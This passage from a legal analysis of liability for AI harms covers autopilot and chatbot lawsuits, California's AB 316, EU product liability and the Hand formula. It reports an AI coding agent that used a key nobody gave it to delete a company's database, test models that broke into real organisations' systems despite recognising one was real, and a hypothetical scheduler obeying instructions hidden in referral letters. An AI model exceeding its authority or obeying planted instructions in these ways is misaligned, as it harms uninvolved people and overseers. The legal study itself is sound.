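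The judge let the claims about defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. After the verdict, Tesla (2025) filed a motion arguing that McGee was the "sole proximate cause". It cited Florida decisions holding that a manufacturer isn't liable just because its product gave a careless person the opportunity to be careless. It also argued that McGee would have crashed with or without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded before trial that he might have been distracted in any car.

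The plaintiffs' lawyer didn't deny McGee's negligence. He argued that Tesla let drivers behave recklessly by keeping Autopilot on after they showed signs of distraction, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. His argument restates the risk standard in ordinary language. If a driver-assistance system is carelessly designed because it lets drivers stop watching the road, a driver who does so can't be a superseding cause. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* treats this as the old problem of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof.

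Tesla's third of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to CBT News, so the full compensation must have been about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In millions of dollars, Tesla's bill was therefore

$$0.33 \times 129 + 200 \approx 243$$

McGee, who had settled earlier, bore two-thirds of the fault, but this reduced Tesla's liability by only about $86 million out of $329 million, because comparative fault does not divide punitive damages. A developer that persuades a jury to blame mostly the user may still owe very large punitive damages if the jury also thinks the developer behaved outrageously.

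Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury had no basis for awarding punitive damages once it found the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't quite follow, because punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, and more than one party can behave badly. The group's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, seems stronger.

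In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee, Electrek reports.

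The plaintiffs sued under product liability law, and the trial was about where Tesla let people use Autopilot, how it monitored them and what it told them. Nobody showed that the software had learned a wrong goal, so the case is not a clear example of goal misgeneralization. But the verdict shows that a jury can find a user twice as responsible as the manufacturer and still hold the manufacturer liable.

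### Suicide and the chatbot cases

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own deliberate act, which ended other people's liability for the death. They made exceptions where the defendant's wrongdoing had caused the victim's state of mind, or where the defendant, such as a psychiatric hospital, had a duty to prevent the death. Lawsuits against chatbot companies are likely to test how far those exceptions reach.

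In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025, so a jury might have given an early answer on whether the boy's own act broke the chain of causation. But Ramakrishnan notes that the company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with four related suits.

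*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) takes its standard example of "autonomous drift" from a scenario based on the Garcia complaint and a related one. Over many exchanges with a vulnerable user, a companion chatbot gradually changes its conversational goals, without anyone telling it to, until it encourages self-harm. The scenario closely resembles goal misgeneralization, but it rests on allegations that no court tested and leaves out how the developer trained the chatbot. If the training rewarded whatever kept users talking, the reward was wrong and the fault was misspecification.

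In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the claims brought by Adam Raine's parents include negligence and strict product liability, each for both design and warnings. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI blames the harm on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. OpenAI adds "in whole or in part", which leaves room for both a complete defence and a reduction in damages. It also alleges that he was already mentally ill, which would help it argue that he might have died anyway.

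The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). Breaking a company's terms doesn't make a use unforeseeable, any more than ignoring the owner's manual made McGee's driving unforeseeable. OpenAI cites its mental-health testing as evidence of care, but the testing also weakens the claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable, because a company that runs such tests has evidently foreseen distressed users.

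The case is in the San Francisco Superior Court, and Ramakrishnan's 2026 article still treats the family's claims as allegations. It is also not a clear example of goal misgeneralization, because a chatbot that goes along with a suicidal teenager may have learned a wrong goal from correct feedback, but it may equally have learned to be agreeable because people rated agreeable answers highly.

### What developers have argued so far

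The developers in the lawsuits Ramakrishnan examined pleaded reasonable care, not unpredictability. Ramakrishnan thinks pleading unpredictability would be dangerous for a developer. A developer that says it had no way to reduce the risk is also saying that it released the model anyway, and a jury might award punitive damages for that.

OpenAI's answer complicates this finding a little because it uses the word "unforeseeable", but it applies the word to Adam's actions, not ChatGPT's. Tesla's August 2025 motion similarly describes Autopilot as state-of-the-art technology that worked within known limits, and blames McGee for the whole accident. Both companies found it more useful to blame a person than to call their own product unpredictable.

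This is weak evidence of how developers will argue. Most of the suits Ramakrishnan lists began in the second half of 2025 or later, and early pleadings tend to include every available defence. These defendants also had a user to blame. The man who came to the hospital with a heart condition did nothing wrong and never used the scheduler, so the scheduler's developer would have to blame the hospital or argue that the system's behaviour was unpredictable.

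### Users and attackers who intend harm

Some misuse shouldn't make a developer liable at all. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner can break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The theft might not have happened without the model, but Ramakrishnan thinks almost no court would hold the developer liable just for releasing it. Courts can reach that result by finding that the developer owed no duty. They have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have driving licences, although some buyers will foreseeably drive badly.

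Some people in the industry, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, go much further and argue that only specific applications of a technology should give rise to liability, not the general model underneath. Ramakrishnan calls this position indefensible but doesn't work out how far liability for misuse should go. In one example, a user commits suicide using information from a model whose developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. Ramakrishnan thinks courts might set a high bar for such claims but should not rule them out.

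When an attacker contributes to harm at the hospital, the developer's liability depends on which precaution it skipped. Suppose a criminal breaks into the hospital's network and changes a patient's readings so that the scheduler puts him last. The developer's failure to run a trial on walk-in patients didn't make this attack more likely, so the developer isn't liable for the harm. But suppose the scheduler reads referral letters and obeys any instruction hidden in them, and someone uses this to move a relative to the top of the list. A developer should stop its agent from taking orders from strangers because they might manipulate it in this way. The attacker's crime therefore probably wouldn't end the developer's liability to a patient who lost his place and died.

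### The deletion of PocketOS's database

When an agent works through many steps, several people may have contributed before anything goes wrong. Yao accepts Lior's point that AI failures are foreseeable in general, but thinks this only helps to establish a duty and doesn't show how to divide the fault. Yao would have courts read the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised.

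In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the agent to approach people, but not to commit him to a large payment, and the log would show where it exceeded that authority. But a log begins only when someone starts using the agent, so if the agent learned a wrong goal in training, the log can show when the goal caused trouble but not why the agent had it.

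On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was a Cursor product running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the data. Accounts collected by the AI Incident Database (2026) and a summary on Bubbles give enough detail to separate each party's contribution.

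| Contribution | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | PocketOS | It gave the agent a routine task in a test version of its system. |
| Credential | PocketOS stored it; Railway's system accepted it | A key created for managing web addresses could also delete live data. |
| Platform | Railway | It deleted the data without asking for confirmation and kept the backups in the same place. |
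| Agent | Cursor and Anthropic | It met an obstacle, found the key in an unrelated file and deleted the data without asking anyone. |

The loss would have been avoided, or much smaller, if any one of the last three had been different, so factual cause doesn't help to choose among them. Superseding cause doesn't either, because each party's carelessness was foreseeable to the others. Companies often leave powerful keys unsecured, which is a reason to train agents not to use keys that nobody gave them. Platforms have a reason to ask for confirmation because customers often delete things by mistake. A court would most likely divide the fault and reduce PocketOS's award by its share.

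PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative". In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted as lifeof_jer, he also blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". He evidently saw no conflict between the agent's initiative and the companies' responsibility. Railway recovered the data within days and changed its deletion policy, Tom's Hardware reports, but PocketOS and its customers had already had about thirty hours of disruption.

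American courts also seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, so PocketOS would probably have had to rely on its contracts. The car-rental businesses had no obvious claim against Anthropic.

The deletion may have been goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on tasks where removing an obstacle was always harmless could have learned "finish the task" instead of "finish the task within the user's permission". But the agent may instead have misjudged what the deletion would affect, which would be a failure of competence. Without evidence about its training, nobody can tell which it was.

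### Misconfigured cybersecurity tests

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 also had several contributors. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), the company had asked Claude models to break into invented targets and retrieve a hidden piece of information, in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models got into the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026.

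Anthropic would have a weak argument that Irregular's misconfiguration was a superseding cause. Companies run such tests in sealed environments because the models may do something harmful, so a leak is the main danger that a careful company checks for. Anthropic admitted that better checks and monitoring on either side could have prevented the incidents. Its instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits, and it had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. It was the deployer as well as the developer, so it had no separate customer to blame. Anthropic could try to reduce the damages owed to organisations that had weak security, though a court may have little sympathy for that argument from an intruder.

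It is harder to say how much the models themselves contributed, and Anthropic changed its view. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation.

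Later tests give a rough idea of whether a better-trained model would have prevented the harm. In a simulated copy of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Suppose the newer models would go wrong only in runs where Mythos 5 also would. Then the share of Mythos 5's harmful runs that a model as cautious as the newer ones would have avoided is

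$$\frac{0.80 - 0.30}{0.80} \approx 0.63$$

Civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, so 63% would be just enough. But a defence expert could point out that the copy was a simulation, that the newer models' output identified it as one before they misbehaved, and that the training that improved them may not have existed when Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no single cause in the training, so these incidents aren't clear cases of goal misgeneralization either. The models pursued their assigned goal but gave too little weight to limits that any sensible person would have assumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in August. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still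 took unauthorised actions. A developer facing a claim over that incident could point to the testers' decision to give access, but not to a mistake in the setup.

### Three versions of the hospital

**The hospital ignored a warning.** Suppose the developer told the hospital that nearly all the urgent patients in its training data had come by ambulance, and that staff should check how the scheduler ranked the others. Nobody checked. The warning helps the developer most on breach, because it lowers the chance of a death. How far it does so depends on how often hospitals act on such warnings. Take the earlier figures for 2026, an expected loss of $100,000 and a trial costing $50,000, and let w be the chance that a hospital would act on the warning and catch the fault. The developer must still run the trial if

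$$(1-w) \times 100{,}000 > 50{,}000$$

or in other words if w is below one half. A developer that has watched most of its customers ignore warnings can't assume that the next one will read them, just as Tesla's 23 recorded strikeouts made it hard to rely on McGee's attention.

If the developer was careless even so, the hospital's failure would normally only divide the damages between them. A jury might put 60% on the hospital and 40% on the developer. The more the hospital knew about the danger, the more likely the developer is to escape liability altogether. A manager who skimmed a document was careless, but one who had seen the scheduler put several sick walk-in patients last, and left it running because correcting the list took too much staff time, made a free and informed decision to accept the danger. Some courts would treat that decision as a superseding cause.

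**The hospital was never warned.** The developer then has very little basis for blaming the hospital, which may have reasonably trusted a product that had passed its tests. Perhaps a nurse saw the man sweating and short of breath in the waiting room and assumed the computer's ranking was right. She may have been careless, and her employer may have to pay a share. But a wrong ranking is dangerous partly because people tend to trust automated rankings, so her failure to step in wouldn't break the chain of causation. The jury would also have to decide how much she could have noticed in a crowded department.

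**The hospital retrained the scheduler.** Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and the model misdiagnoses a patient. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may be liable, but the developer would not be unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless. This seems right if the retraining introduced the fault.

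Retraining may also leave an old fault in place. The obvious check is to run the version the developer delivered on the man's record and those of the patients ahead of him. If that version also ranks him last, the preference for ambulances probably came from the developer, and the hospital at most missed a chance to remove it when retraining. If the delivered version puts him near the top, the developer has a strong argument that the hospital caused the death.

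The result could also depend on both the developer's training and the hospital's retraining. Li and colleagues found that identical fine-tuning can produce different values in two models because of what each had learned earlier. The delivered scheduler might have relied on ambulance arrival only slightly, too little to misrank anyone, until the hospital's data strengthened that reliance. To find out, an expert could apply the hospital's retraining to a version without that reliance and see where it ranks the man. Only the developer can build such a version from the original training data, so the family would need the developer's help or a court order.

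## Laws that restrict the defence that the AI acted on its own

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has expressly barred the scheduler's developer from arguing that the system acted on its own. The developer could still blame the hospital for ignoring a warning or retraining the system carelessly. European product liability law also leaves little room for the defence that the AI acted on its own, though its rules work differently. The US federal government has so far produced only proposals and statements.

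### The text of the California statute

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section has three short subdivisions.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. The definition sets no minimum size or level of risk. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the bill to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models, so a hospital scheduler clearly qualifies. A program that only follows rules its programmers wrote, like the trading programs in the Singapore case, may fall outside the definition because it doesn't infer anything, but then its owner couldn't argue that it acted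 autonomously.

Subdivision (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This covers the developer, a hospital that retrained the scheduler and a hospital that only switched it on. The bar also applies to claims other than negligence, such as those for defamation or a defective product.

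The bar provides that the argument "shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert" it. The first clause means the developer would gain nothing by persuading the jury that the agent acted alone. The second should let the family's lawyer ask the judge to strike the argument from the developer's written answer, or object if the developer's lawyer raises it in a closing speech.

Subdivision (c) preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". The developer can therefore still argue that the man would have died even with prompt treatment, or that a reasonable company would not have expected the scheduler to misrank patients. The drafting is clumsy, since evidence isn't a defence and the plaintiff normally has to prove causation and foreseeability anyway.

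The same subdivision still allows evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A developer might argue that the agent is an "entity" and should bear part of the fault. Accepting this argument would restore part of the defence that subdivision (b) removes, so a court should read "entity" to mean a company, a hospital or another body that people can sue.

### What supporters and opponents thought it changed

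Air Canada made the best-known attempt to blame an AI system. In 2022, its chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket for his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to apply before the flight. The airline argued, in the words of the British Columbia tribunal that heard the case, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. The case was a poor test of the defence, because a company is responsible for what its website tells customers, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

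The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with the defence that an AI acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis written for the final Assembly vote, calls the bill "largely preemptive". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the defence would have worked in California even without a statute barring it.

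Supporters wanted the question settled before anyone litigated it. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's two sponsors, compares an AI company to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame onto the dog. The letter describes a modest aim of making AI developers "equally responsible or not responsible" for their machines as the makers of any other machine.

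TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, feared that the bill would impose strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, complained that legislators were deciding which defences to bar before deciding when people could sue over AI.

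TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later raised a narrower and better objection. They accepted the bill's purpose but warned that a court might use it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. Their worry was reasonable, because the bill then contained only the definition and the bar on the defence. On 2 September 2025 the Senate added subdivision (c), which preserves that evidence in nearly the same words as the objection.

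The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition, although the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed both groups as opponents on the day of the change. The Senate then passed the bill 38–0 and the Assembly 78–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The two sides also expected different effects on the courts. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that removing a defence may improve plaintiffs' chances and so encourage more of them to sue, with each day in court costing about $10,500 in staff time. The Children's Advocacy Institute predicted fewer motions and appeals and earlier settlements. Both could be right if more suits are filed but each takes less time. If the defence was as weak as the bill's supporters believed, neither effect should be large.

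### Where an argument about foreseeability becomes the barred defence

The man's family would want to quote one sentence from the legislative record. In spring 2025, staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee wrote that an AI system's autonomy might lead defendants to argue that it "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The California Legislature's September analysis repeats the sentence, even though by then subdivision (c) expressly preserved evidence on foreseeability.

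The developer would answer that the sentence was written before subdivision (c), and that a staff analysis can't override the words of a statute. The developer should win that point, because the example in the same analysis also depends on foreseeability. In the example, a hypothetical company, XYZ Corp., sells navigation software for driverless cars without testing it around construction zones. A car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian establishes proximate cause because anyone making such software should expect road closures. Under AB 316, the claim succeeds if the pedestrian proves the faulty design or testing, even if the software acted autonomously.

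Under these laws, a developer can still argue that an AI system's behaviour was unforeseeable, but the argument has to be about what a reasonable developer could have known. The laws bar the argument if it depends only on the system having acted on its own. Similarly, a carmaker could argue that no engineer could have known its brakes would fail in heavy rain, but it could not defend itself by saying only that the brakes failed by themselves.

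| Argument by the scheduler's developer | Open under section 1714.46? |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to put the man last, so the agent caused his death. | No |
| In 2020, no reasonable developer would have expected misranking after such good test results. | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability and reasonable care |
| Nobody can foresee what a trained system will do, so its developer isn't liable for surprises. | Probably not |
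| Hospital staff saw sick walk-in patients at the bottom of the list and left the scheduler running. | Yes, as evidence of the hospital's fault |
| After the sale, the scheduler taught itself to favour ambulance arrivals. | Not if the argument stops there, but the developer can blame the staff whose corrections taught it |

The third argument is the hardest to classify because it is phrased in terms of foreseeability. But it would apply to every system that meets the definition in subdivision (a), so accepting it would leave subdivision (b) without effect. If a judge instead excluded all evidence that a system was hard to predict, the words about foreseeability in subdivision (c) would be redundant. Courts try to give effect to every part of a statute, so they should hear evidence about how predictable this scheduler was, given its training and tests, but reject the claim that AI is unpredictable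 by nature.

The same distinction applies to superseding cause. The developer can still argue that a hacker or a hospital manager did something so extraordinary that the developer's liability should end, but it can't make that argument about the ranking itself.

The section may change the law little, since common-law rules already made it hard to treat an AI system's choice as a superseding cause. It could matter more in front of a jury. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people readily treated an AI system as the main cause of a loss when it had chosen its own method, so a defence lawyer who can't invite jurors to blame the system loses an appealing argument. Jurors will still hear what the agent did, because the family has to tell them.

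A developer also takes a risk with the jury if it stresses how surprising its system's conduct was. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, the litigation consultant Monroy warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable sign that its safeguards were inadequate.

### No ruling so far

No court appears to have published a ruling that applies section 1714.46. The first will most likely come from San Francisco. An order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) deals with coordinating suits against OpenAI from Los Angeles and San Francisco. Coordination lets one judge handle similar cases from different counties. The families were still fighting those cases on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the suit of a Lebanese father whose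 15-year-old son had died.

These cases might never test the section. In its answer to the Raine family, OpenAI blames Adam, not ChatGPT, and subdivision (c) lets a defendant blame another person.

Some of the suits began before the section took effect, so it may not apply to them. California courts presume that a new statute doesn't change the legal consequences of past conduct, but a statute that only clarifies existing law can apply to earlier events. The plaintiffs would therefore argue that the section only clarified the law, quoting the committees' view that the defence would have failed anyway. OpenAI would argue that the section changed the law, quoting the Appropriations staff, who thought that removing the defence might improve plaintiffs' chances.

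### The European rules on learning products and other people's acts

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, contains no ban on blaming the AI. It makes the argument largely irrelevant, because the claimant has to prove only damage, a defect and a causal link between them. Article 4 counts software as a product, so the scheduler's developer is a manufacturer. (Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is outside the directive.)

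Under Article 7 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after the sale. Recital 32, which is explanatory and not binding, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An American developer would argue that behaviour learned after the sale was an intervening cause, but under the directive the capacity to learn such behaviour can help make the product defective.

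Manufacturers have a defence if the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. But Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, or from a lack of updates needed for safety, and the matter was within the manufacturer's control. So if a developer can still update the scheduler that started to favour ambulance arrivals only after six months of corrections by hospital staff, it will probably be liable for the drift. The defence doesn't apply to the original scheduler, because its defect was already there on the day of the sale. Neither rule affects the separate defence for defects that science could not have discovered.

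Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. The recitals' example is an attacker who exploits a security flaw in the product. A court can reduce the award only for the fault of the injured person, or of someone that person is responsible for.

California law is more generous to the developer here. Its courts let a claimant collect all the financial losses from any one defendant, but each defendant pays only its own share of the non-economic damages, such as those for loss of companionship. Suppose the man's family wins $10 million, of which $4 million is for financial losses, and the jury puts 40% of the fault on the developer and 60% on the hospital. The most the family can collect from the developer in California is

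$$4 + 0.40 \times 6 = 6.4 \text{ million dollars}$$

Under the directive, the developer would owe all the damages that national law allows and would then have to recover what it could from the hospital.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not damage to property or loss of data used only for work. Only individuals can claim, so a company like PocketOS could not. The directive also does not govern negligence claims. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing them.

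Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, the man's family can't sue the developer under the directive itself, because a directive binds governments, not companies. A judge there must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as possible but can't rewrite it, and a statute that limits "products" to physical objects might leave little room for that interpretation.

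### Safety laws that name autonomous misconduct

Two American states have also passed laws that make it harder for developers of the largest models to claim that a harm surprised them. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. It requires the biggest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

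The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, two of which concern a model acting on its own. In one, the model evades the control of its developer or user. In the other, it acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, including any loss of control over a frontier model that injures or kills even one person.

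New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm" to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Such harm could result from, among other things, a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Under that version's rule on intervening causes, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of them, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it. Developers had no such protection for harm that the model inflicted itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

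Neither statute lets an injured person sue for a violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law lost liability provisions and that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. But both laws can help a plaintiff prove negligence. A developer that must write down how it deals with a model that steals or escapes its control would struggle to claim that it had never considered such behaviour. The published framework is also dated, which helps a court avoid judging in hindsight what the developer could have foreseen.

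This evidence has limits. SB 53 covers only "foreseeable" risks, so a developer could argue that an incident fell outside the definition. Like most of the published research, the laws also contain no estimate of how likely the danger is. Neither law would help the man's family much, because the scheduler is almost certainly not a frontier model. The laws would help most against a company whose general-purpose agent broke into someone's bank account, since both describe that kind of conduct quite closely.

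### Proposals and statements in Washington

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has taken a position close to California's, but only in speeches. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, criticised companies for describing AI agents as if they were people. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He added that it was too early for new laws and that the FTC should use its existing powers.

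The comparison with a tool works best when an agent follows its instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports Ferguson as saying that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, records later showed that it had followed its instructions. Goal misgeneralization is the opposite case, since nobody told the scheduler to prefer ambulances. The developer would still be responsible for building and selling the scheduler, but Ferguson's argument doesn't explain why.

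Ferguson's views also don't support holding developers liable in general. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to penalising a developer for the possibility that other people would misuse a tool with many purposes, and the FTC cancelled the order while he was chairman. An FTC chairman's opinion also doesn't bind a state court hearing a negligence claim.

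On 30 September 2026, a senior official told Reuters that the FTC was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies for possible dangers to consumers (BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Technology leaders had signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The accord isn't a statute, but Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could act against companies that break their promises.

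Also on 30 September, several senators from both parties called for legislation to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

Criminal liability would require changes to the wording of the law as well as political support. At a Senate hearing that week, the law professor Paul Ohm agreed that an agent's acts are not independent of its creators, but pointed out that existing hacking laws are a poor fit for such acts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. If a company's agent breaks into a stranger's system without being told to, the company may have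 been careless, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone there intended the break-in.

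## When the risk was foreseeable but could not be prevented

California's statute stops the developer from blaming the scheduler, but the man's family must still prove that the company was careless. Showing that it foresaw the harm is not enough. An anaesthetist knows that a few patients will die under anaesthetic but goes ahead because the operations are worth the risk and no reasonable precaution would remove it. The developer may argue that it was in the same position, because it knew the scheduler might learn a wrong goal and the man died even though it had taken every reasonable precaution.

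### Which precautions are worth their cost

Learned Hand set out his formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. The bargee, the employee in charge of the barge, had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand weighed the burden of keeping him aboard against the chance that the barge would break loose, multiplied by the damage that would follow. The harbor was crowded in wartime, so Hand thought it fair to expect a bargee aboard during working hours.

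A developer usually has several precautions to choose from, and each removes only part of the risk. The formula then applies to the part it removes. Skipping a precaution is careless if

$$B < (P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{with}}) \times L$$

where the two P's are the chances of a death without the precaution and with it.

All the figures in this example are invented. The earlier estimates for 2026 were a 1 in 100 chance that the scheduler kills someone and a loss of $10 million for a death, which give an expected loss of $100,000. A trial at a second hospital with many walk-in patients would find and fix four out of five wrong goals. A nurse who checked every ranking would stop nine out of ten dangerous rankings. Waiting six months for a better training method would halve the chance of a wrong goal.

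| Precaution | Burden | Expected loss avoided, if taken alone | Expected loss avoided, if taken after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial at a second hospital | $50,000 | $80,000 | – |
| Nurse checks every ranking | $70,000 | $90,000 | $18,000 |
| Release six months later | $400,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

A developer that skips both the trial and the nurse is careless. One that runs the trial need not also pay for the nurse, because only $20,000 of expected loss is left for her to reduce. The estimate of the nurse's benefit is also generous, since people tend to trust automated rankings. If she stopped only half of the dangerous rankings, she would cost more than she saved even without a trial.

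The burden of delay includes harm to patients as well as the developer's lost sales. If the scheduler gets most patients treated sooner, some of them will suffer during the six months the hospital doesn't have it. But if the better method were only three days away, waiting would cost less than $7,000, and the developer should wait even after a successful trial.

Jurors don't normally do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Written standards may give them more specific guidance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what reasonable practice is.

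After the trial, a 1 in 500 chance of a death remains, and nothing in the table would reduce it at a reasonable price. If 500 similar hospitals buy the scheduler, on average one patient will die even though nobody was careless, and that patient's family will lose a negligence claim.

### Proving that the precaution would have worked

A family that has identified a careless omission must also show that it caused the death. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand did not blame the bargee's absence for the barge breaking loose, because the men who handled its lines would have ignored any protest from the bargee. But a bargee aboard would have found the leak and called for help, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat. His absence therefore reduced what the barge's owner could recover for the sinking, but not for the collision.

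With an AI system, it is often possible to give only a probability that a precaution would have prevented the harm. As with Claude Mythos 5's simulated attacks, that probability is the share of the risk that the precaution would have removed, provided the precaution never makes things worse. It is 80% for the trial, 90% for the nurse and exactly 50% for the delay. A civil claimant needs more than 50%, so a family whose only complaint was early release would narrowly fail.

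Safety work on large models often consists of many partial measures, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the developer carelessly skipped three independent checks, each of which would have cut the risk by 30%. Any one of them alone would probably not have saved the man, but all three together would have cut the risk by 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The family should therefore argue that the developer was careless to skip all three, and a judge should not make them prove causation one check at a time.

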